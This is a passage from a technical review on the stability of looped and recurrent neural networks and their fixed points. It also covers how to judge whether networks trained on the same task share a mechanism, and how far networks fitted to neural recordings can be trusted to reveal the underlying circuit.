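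Earlier tests had shown that Ouro gets worse when it runs more loops than in training, whereas Huginn stays as good or improves. Since the two models differ in many ways, Blayney and colleagues also trained small versions of Parcae that differed only in the carry, the fraction of the state that the model copies directly into the next loop. Training used 8 loops on average and never more than 16. In runs longer than those in training, the predictions stayed about as good with a carry of 0.25, but with a carry of 1 the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

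This is good evidence that stability makes extra loops safe, but not that they help. Loops can improve the answer only before the state settles, because after that each one produces the same state and the same answer.

### The carry and the full Jacobian

The carry is tempting as a measure of stability because an analyst can read it straight from the weights. Parcae's update has the form

$$h(t+1) = A\,h(t) + Bx + R(h(t),x),$$

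where A is the carry and R contains the nonlinear part of the layers. Blayney and colleagues measured spectral radii of 0.45 to 0.52 for A in three language models converted to loops. But R also depends on the state, so the Jacobian is A plus the derivative of R. In one dimension, a carry of 0.5 and a slope of 0.6 in R add up to 1.1, which is unstable. A carry of 1.2 with a slope of −0.5 gives 0.7, which is stable.

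Buehlmaier measured the difference in small models with random weights, 32 channels per token, and the same carry in every channel. The spectral margin is 1 minus the spectral radius. The table gives averages over the models that settled, and the time constants are calculated from the average spectral radii.

| Carry | Margin of the carry | Margin of the full Jacobian | Time constant from the carry | Time constant from the full Jacobian |
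|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.159 | 0.8 loops | 5.8 loops |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.104 | 1.4 loops | 9.1 loops |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.053 | 2.8 loops | 18 loops |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.026 | 9.5 loops | 38 loops |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 19 loops | 83 loops |

Judging by the carry alone, one would expect these models to settle four to seven times faster than they do. In this design, the full margin can never be larger than the carry's margin. The normalisation layers subtract each token's mean, so adding the same number to all of a token's channels doesn't change the output of R. Only the carry acts on such a displacement, so the carry is an eigenvalue of the full Jacobian.

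One or two of the ten models at each carry didn't settle within 20,000 loops. A carry below 1 keeps their states bounded and guarantees that a fixed point exists, but the state may never reach it. At a carry of 0.9, the average margin fell by about a third with each doubling of the width, up to 256 channels. An analyst can't infer from this how large the margin is in a trained language model, and should measure it with power iteration.

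### A stable point without the answer

Buehlmaier also trained a model, always with eight loops, to copy a symbol across a gap of six positions. Each token could see only itself and the token before it, so the symbol had to travel one position per loop. The spectral radius at the fixed point fell from 0.84 before training to 0.72 after.

The model's accuracy was 100 per cent after 8 loops, 89 per cent after 9 and 42 per cent after 10. From 12 loops onwards, accuracy was at chance. Training had made the fixed point more stable, but the model could no longer decode the answer there. When the number of loops varied between 7 and 16 during training, accuracy was high throughout that range and lower outside it.

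The Continuous Thought Machine can also settle without answering correctly. Hannagan froze the activities after tick 4 and let the memory continue to average them. The network became more confident, but its accuracy at the last tick fell from 73 to 28 per cent. Freezing them after tick 10 or 20 reduced it to 2 or 3 per cent. The memory apparently needs the range of states along the path, but their order doesn't matter. Feeding the same states into the memory in random order left the final accuracy at 72 per cent.

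Work on looped models has explained their convergence and stability much better than their computation. In the three-bit memory and the sentiment networks, the fixed points helped explain how the network arrived at its output. For Huginn and Parcae, we know that the state settles, but we have no comparable explanation of how the loop turns a mathematics problem into its solution.

### Right and wrong fixed points in Sudoku

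Fixed points are more closely linked to answers in the hierarchical reasoning model, which has 27 million parameters and solves puzzles such as Sudoku. A low-level module updates its state several times while the high-level state stays constant, and then the high-level state updates once (Es'kin and Smorkalov, 2026, *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*). An analyst could search for fixed points of the low-level updates alone or of the whole cycle.

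Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied a larger repeating unit, the segment, which includes both modules. The model's training assumes that its state stops changing once it has found the solution. At a fixed point, the exact effect of a weight θ is

$$\frac{\partial h^*}{\partial\theta} = (I-J^{\mathrm{rec}})^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta},$$

and training saves work by leaving out the inverse. For a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.9, this makes the effect ten times too small.

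The assumption held on hard puzzles that the model solved, but on very easy ones, with one row or one cell missing, the model kept a correct answer only about 75 per cent of the time. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed these failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent.

On many hard puzzles, the state stayed near a wrong answer for several segments. Sometimes it never left, and sometimes it suddenly jumped to the correct solution. Ren and Liu describe the right and wrong answers as rival attractors. A state started near either one moved towards it first. Running the model on relabelled copies of each puzzle and choosing the answer by vote raised accuracy to 73.2 per cent, which suggests that a different route through the state space can avoid the wrong answer.

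But a state that eventually leaves a wrong answer can't have been in an attractor's basin, since the input is constant and the update is deterministic. That wrong answer is more likely to be a saddle or a ghost. Ren and Liu plotted the states in two dimensions and reported no eigenvalues, so their results don't distinguish between the two. An analyst could tell them apart by minimising q from the states where the model lingers, since q falls to zero at a saddle but not at a ghost. Neither result would explain how a segment finds the missing digits. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies that problem by changing internal states and training probes to decode them, without analysing fixed points.

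Other researchers build convergence into the model. Es'kin and Smorkalov trained a model with 5 million parameters to approach a stable equilibrium, and it solved 93.7 per cent of the hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 87.4 per cent for an earlier model of the same size. They also changed other parts of the training, so the gain may not come from convergence alone. *Solve the Loop* (2026) defines a model's output by a fixed-point equation. In both cases the stability is partly a design choice, so finding it afterwards is weak evidence of what the network learned.

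### The Jacobian lens is a different tool

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, also use Jacobians to study Ouro and Huginn, but they don't linearise around fixed points. Their lens is the average derivative of a later layer's state with respect to an earlier one's,

$$J_{\mathrm{lens}} = \text{average over prompts of }\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{later}}}{\partial h_{\mathrm{earlier}}},$$

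calculated from 1,000 passages of text. They multiply an intermediate state by this matrix and convert the result into words with the model's output weights.

The recurrent Jacobian at a fixed point describes one update at one state for one input. The update leaves that state unchanged, so we can apply the matrix repeatedly and read stability from its eigenvalues. The lens covers a stretch of layers that usually starts and ends at different states, and it averages over many inputs, so its eigenvalues don't show whether the loop is stable. Averaging can also hide strong effects. If a displacement keeps its sign on half the prompts and reverses it on the other half, the average is zero, even though the displacement is passed on at full strength on every prompt.

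In Ouro, the lens can carry a concept to the end of a loop but not into the next. For a prompt about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, the concept of Italy was present in both the second and third loops, but the lens couldn't carry it from one to the other. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which makes the state readable as words at the end of every loop. The next loop then re-encodes it in a different form.

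In Huginn, the lens works over only about two loops. This short range is compatible with a stable loop, because near a fixed point the derivative across k loops is approximately the k-th power of the recurrent Jacobian, which shrinks towards zero as k grows if the point is an attractor. Wang and Reid intervened on the input that Huginn receives at each loop and found that the model maintains a concept by recomputing it from that input instead of storing it. A settled loop can keep information about its prompt in this way, because its fixed point depends on the input even after the influence of the starting state has faded.

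## Whether networks trained on one task share a mechanism

Many of the results so far each come from a single trained network. Sussillo and Barak described one flip-flop network in detail, and Yamaguti and Nakamura traced the switch between two rhythms in one network out of 20. Analysing one network is enough if training from different random initial weights produces the same mechanism, but otherwise the analysis describes only one of several ways of doing the task.

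### Thousands of networks on three tasks

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained networks on the three-bit memory, the sine-wave task and a context task. They used every combination of four architectures, two activation functions (tanh and rectified linear), three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of these 96 combinations from 30 random starts, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

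Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) compares the geometry of two networks' activity. It keeps the directions that contain most of each network's variance, then finds the linear combinations of them that correlate most strongly between the two networks. When networks trained on the same task were compared this way, they clustered by architecture and activation function.

The second comparison used the graphs from the section on isolated fixed points, whose arrows show where the state goes from each point. It measured the distance between the networks' tables of arrow weights, with the fixed points ordered by the network's output. By this measure, the flip-flop networks were very similar whatever their architecture. They largely shared the same layout of memories and saddles, although the geometry of their activity varied.

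SVCCA could also mislead analysts about function. In the context task, trained rectified linear networks were on average more similar to untrained ones than to trained tanh networks. An analyst who relied on SVCCA would therefore group networks that can do the task with networks that can't.

The graphs are also limited to comparing networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded those without the most common number. The discarded networks were less than 10 per cent of the population, but they were also the most likely to have a different layout. In some of them, the search for fixed points may just have been incomplete. The graphs leave out time constants as well. In the context task, vanilla networks added up the input with a single slow mode, whereas gated networks had many more eigenvalues near 1 and spread the sum over several modes.

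### Three ways to solve a two-step task

A small example shows how networks can do a task equally well with different dynamics. Suppose a linear network with two units, h(t+1) = Wh(t), has to take the state from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in exactly two steps. Three matrices that do this are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.71 \\ 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = -W_1, \quad W_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1/6 & -1/48 \\ 4/3 & 7/12 \end{pmatrix},$$

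where 0.71 stands for 1/√2.

| Step | W₁ | W₂ | W₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (0.17, 1.33) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | (−0.02, 0.58) |
| 10 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.005) |

W₁, W₂ and W₃ all have zero error at step 2, and each has only one fixed point, the origin. But W₁ and W₂ rotate the state forever, while W₃ moves it through the target and then to zero.

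Training that changes the weights gradually can't get from W₁ to W₂ without making errors on the way. Every two-by-two matrix satisfies

$$W^2 = \operatorname{tr}(W)\,W - \det(W)\,I,$$

where the trace, tr(W), is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the trace is zero, W² only rescales (1, 0) and can't turn it into (0, 1). The trace is 1.41 for W₁ and −1.41 for W₂, so any continuous path between them passes through a matrix that fails the task. W₁ and W₃ both have a positive trace, and a continuous path of exact solutions does connect them. Along it, the endless rotation turns into decay with no change in the error.

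In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) analysed this linear task and trained 10,000 two-unit tanh networks on a continuous-time version, with the target at time 10. Some networks had an attractor near the target and others a limit cycle that passed near it. In a third kind, the state grew briefly, passed through the target and then decayed to zero. Some solutions formed one continuous family, along which the dynamics changed, and others lay in disconnected regions. The starting weights largely determined which kind a network learned.

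### Tasks with an answer only at the end

Turner and colleagues found similar variety in larger networks. They trained 400 vanilla networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks:

- compare the heights of two pulses separated by a delay
- compare the lengths of two intervals
- reproduce an interval, by waiting as long after a second pulse as the time between the first and second

In the first task, some networks held the height of the first pulse at a slow point and others on a limit cycle. In the third task, some networks followed the same path through state space during both intervals, while others used separate paths. One network with a shared path responded even without the second pulse if the wait was longer than the training trials allowed.

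Many of these mechanisms depend on transient activity, which a comparison of fixed points alone would miss. The researchers therefore ran each network for a long time with and without further pulses, then merged states that had the same output and the same past and future under each input. This produced a small graph of each network's possible behaviour. Four graphs covered 93 per cent of the 400 networks that reproduced intervals. But the most common graph among GRUs did not appear in any of the 400 vanilla networks, so a large sample of one architecture can miss a mechanism that another usually learns.

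These graphs leave out geometry and most timing, and they include only states that task inputs can reach. But they show differences that fixed-point graphs would not show, such as in the response to an unexpected pulse.

Turner and colleagues also tested the context task, where networks differed only in degree. They suggest that networks agreed more on the 2019 tasks because those tasks require an informative output at every moment, whereas Turner and colleagues' own three tasks require one only at the end. This is plausible, since a network that doesn't have to produce an informative output during a delay can store the information in more ways. The sentiment networks are a partial exception, because most architectures developed a line attractor even though only the final output counted.

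### When the training set-up changes the solution

*Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* (Kay, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) varied the training set-up. The networks learned which of two neighbouring items ranks higher in a hidden order of seven (A above B, B above C, and so on), and were then tested on pairs they had never seen, such as B and D. The two items arrived one after the other, so the network had to remember the first.

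Training changed both the input and recurrent weights in some networks, while in others the input weights stayed random. The researchers also used five training regimes, which differed in the strength of the initial weights and in the penalties on strong weights and high activity. The table shows how many of 200 networks, all of which had learned the training pairs, ranked every new pair correctly.

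| Constraint during training | All weights trained | Only recurrent weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 200 | 200 |
| High | 200 | 181 |
| Intermediate | 198 | 165 |
| Low | 192 | 110 |
| Lowest | 162 | 65 |

The dynamics varied as well. With the strongest constraints, the activity typically completed about half an oscillation during the delay. If training could change only the recurrent weights, this oscillation was enough to solve the task. If training could also change the input weights, the networks used a solution Kay and colleagues call "subtractive". The two kinds of network also predicted opposite effects of item order on response times.

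These comparisons rely on the directions with the most variance. As the sentiment GRU showed, an important mechanism can lie outside them.

Even when all networks trained on a task share a mechanism, the task may not require it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains networks one after another and penalises each new one if a linear model can predict its activity from that of the earlier ones. The later networks used neither fixed-point attractors nor slow manifolds on any task tested, and tended to hold information in activity patterns that kept changing. Some also performed better under difficult conditions outside their training. The usual fixed points therefore partly reflect the biases of ordinary training, which a brain may not share.

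### Measuring the spread

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked what makes solutions more or less alike. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, usually 50 per condition, and stopped training at the same error within each task. To compare dynamics they used dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues introduced in *Beyond geometry* (2023). It has three steps:

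1. Represent each network's activity over time in a higher-dimensional space, for example by stacking several successive states.
2. Fit a matrix A that predicts the next point in this space from the current one.
3. Rotate or reflect one network's matrix until it matches the other's as closely as possible, and measure what difference is left.

In symbols,

$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C}\,\left\lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1}\right\rVert_F,$$

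where C is any rotation or reflection and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Applied directly to the three matrices above, this formula gives a distance of 2.0 between W₁ and W₂ but only 1.1 between W₁ and W₃. So the two closest networks are one whose state rotates forever and one whose state fades to zero. DSA measures how similarly two networks move their states from step to step, so networks a small distance apart can still behave differently in the long run.

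DSA also uses only the activity in the data, so a saddle can't affect the distance if no trial passes near it. Because DSA allows only rotations and reflections, the distance can be nonzero even between two descriptions of the same network, such as its activations and its firing rates. *Beyond DSA* (2026) proposes a comparison based on conjugacy, the kind of coordinate change used in the Hartman–Grobman theorem. If that change need only be continuous, the comparison can miss differences in how quickly activity grows or decays.

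Huang and colleagues measured how much dynamics varied between networks by averaging the DSA distance over pairs of networks. To compare weights, they reordered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, then took the difference. To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the delay or trial and measured how much the error varied between networks.

| Increase in | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
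|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Network size | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalties for low rank or sparse weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Feature learning here means how much training changes a network's internal activity, rather than leaving the network to rely on its random starting weights. Larger networks normally do less of it, so Huang and colleagues held it constant when they varied network size.

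Making the task harder can also change the fixed points. When networks that compared two pulses had to output the size of the difference as well as its sign, they developed additional line attractors, and their dynamics became more similar across networks.

An average distance can't show whether the solutions fall into groups. Suppose 50 networks form two equal groups, with a distance of 0 within each group and 1 between them. The average over all pairs is 0.51, the same as if every pair were 0.51 apart. A map of the individual distances would distinguish the two cases.

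### Networks fitted to recordings

The problem is harder when the network is meant to model a brain. Researchers train such a network to reproduce recorded activity and treat its fixed points as a hypothesis about the animal's circuit, as with the mouse networks in the section on the Jacobian. But the recordings usually cover only a small fraction of that circuit.

*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two simulated circuits that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, and the other was a feedforward chain with no slow mode, like the one in the section on the Jacobian.

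They recorded 5 per cent of the units in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five hidden dimensions. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both appeared to be line attractors. On a published score, log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the two longest time constants, anything above 1 counts as an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, meaning τ₁ was more than 64 times τ₂, even though the chain is not a line attractor.

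A single recorded unit is enough to see why. Take a chain of D units, each with a time constant of 1. Every unit receives its own noise and the activity of the unit before it. We record only the last one and fit a single unit that excites itself with weight a. With unlimited data and no penalty on the weight, the formula that Qian and colleagues derive gives

$$a = 1-\frac1V, \qquad \text{time constant} = \frac{1}{1-a} = V,$$

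where V is the variance of the recorded unit divided by the variance it would have without the chain.

| Units in the chain | Fitted self-excitation | Fitted time constant | Longest true time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 11.3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 35.7 | 1 |

The hidden units pass on slowly varying activity, and the fitted unit can reproduce it only by exciting itself. Recording several units at the end of the chain doesn't remove the error. As the hidden part gets longer, the fit recovers the connections among the recorded units but also gives the unit next to the hidden part a self-excitation close to 1.

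The error does not occur in every circuit. Qian and colleagues prove that if the true connection matrix is normal, the fit can't have a longer time constant than the circuit's slowest mode. The fit recovers the line if the circuit is symmetric and close enough to a perfect line attractor. But experimenters rarely know whether a circuit is normal. In nonlinear networks with low-rank connections, fitting to a partial recording could also produce stable fixed points and limit cycles that the true network lacked.

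A good fit to the recorded activity therefore can't establish that the circuit has an attractor. Qian and colleagues recommend perturbing the circuit directly. The effect of a push along a line attractor should persist, while in a chain it should disappear once it has passed through the remaining units.

### Fits to systems with a known mechanism

One reply is to test the fitting method on simulated systems where the right answer is known. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) does this with a simulated zebrafish, in which one population of neurons depends on input from another. An unconstrained model largely missed this input and relied on spurious recurrent dynamics within the second population, much like the fits to the chain. Another model, given a map of which connections between the populations exist but not their strengths, correctly inferred the pattern of signs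 and strengths. After a large perturbation, it closely followed the true recovery, while the unconstrained model oscillated.

*JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) fits many conditions with one model. Each trial has a context vector, a short list of numbers that a second network turns into the recurrent weights for that trial. Training adjusts the second network and the vectors together to reproduce the activity. The recurrent weights have low rank, which reduces the number of solutions that fit.

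In one test, Jamkhandi and colleagues fitted JEDI to the activity of a network trained to remember a direction and respond after a delay. Earlier work had described this network's fixed points. JEDI reproduced the activity well (R² = 0.94), and its fixed points had closely similar shapes in each phase of the task, including an approximate ring for the remembered directions. The similarity of the fixed points is better evidence than the fit alone, although it was judged from shapes in plots of the activity's main directions. To answer Qian and colleagues, the match would also have to hold when JEDI receives the activity of only a small fraction of the units.

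In another test, they drove a network with sine waves of 1 to 10 Hz and found that the eigenvalues of JEDI's weights spread further along the imaginary axis as the frequency rose. The rhythm came from the input, but JEDI's equations have no term for an external input, so it could reproduce the rhythm only through its recurrent weights. They count the result as a success because the eigenvalues reflect the rhythm in the data, but in a brain recording an analyst could easily mistake such a rhythm for one that the circuit generates itself.

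*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) makes a related point about the classic model of the nerve impulse. Fitting more recordings of current made the fitted descriptions vary less, but this did not establish that they had recovered the true dynamics, because fits can agree when they share an error.

### How many networks to train

The number of networks to train depends on how rare a mechanism the analyst is willing to miss. If a fraction p of networks use some other mechanism, the chance of finding none of them among n independently trained networks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows, for each n, the largest p for which this chance is at least 5 per cent.

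| Networks analysed, all with the same mechanism | Another mechanism could still occur in up to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 400 | 0.7% |

Thirty networks are a reasonable minimum for a claim about what training usually produces, though one is enough to show that a mechanism is possible. Either claim covers only networks trained in the same way, so even 400 networks of one architecture provide little evidence about another.

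It makes sense to vary only the random starting weights first. After that, the analyst can train smaller sets of networks with a different architecture, initial weight strength, network size or penalty, and with small changes to the task, such as a longer delay. Penalties need particular care because they can produce similarities between networks that the task does not require. In Yamaguti and Nakamura's networks, the units that generated the slowest rhythm stayed largely separate from the others in every training run, but the way the networks switched between faster rhythms varied.

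The analyst should also test each network on trials outside its training, such as those with longer delays, larger inputs or unexpected pulses. These tests take little compute and often distinguish mechanisms that look the same on ordinary trials. Grouping the networks by their results before searching for fixed points helps the analyst choose an example from each group.

A report of the results should include:

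- how many networks the researchers trained, how many learned the task, and which they excluded
- how many networks had each mechanism, and how the researchers chose the one they show in detail
- the number and stability of the fixed points in every network, with the search settings
- the settings of any similarity measure, and the distance it gives between two samples of activity from the same network, since differences between networks mean little unless they are larger than this

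For a network fitted to recordings, the report should also give the estimated fraction of the circuit that was recorded. The researchers can then simulate a feedforward chain, record the same fraction of its units and apply the same fitting method to those recordings. If the method finds a line attractor in the simulated data, finding one in the real data is only weak evidence that the circuit has one, until a perturbation experiment supports it.
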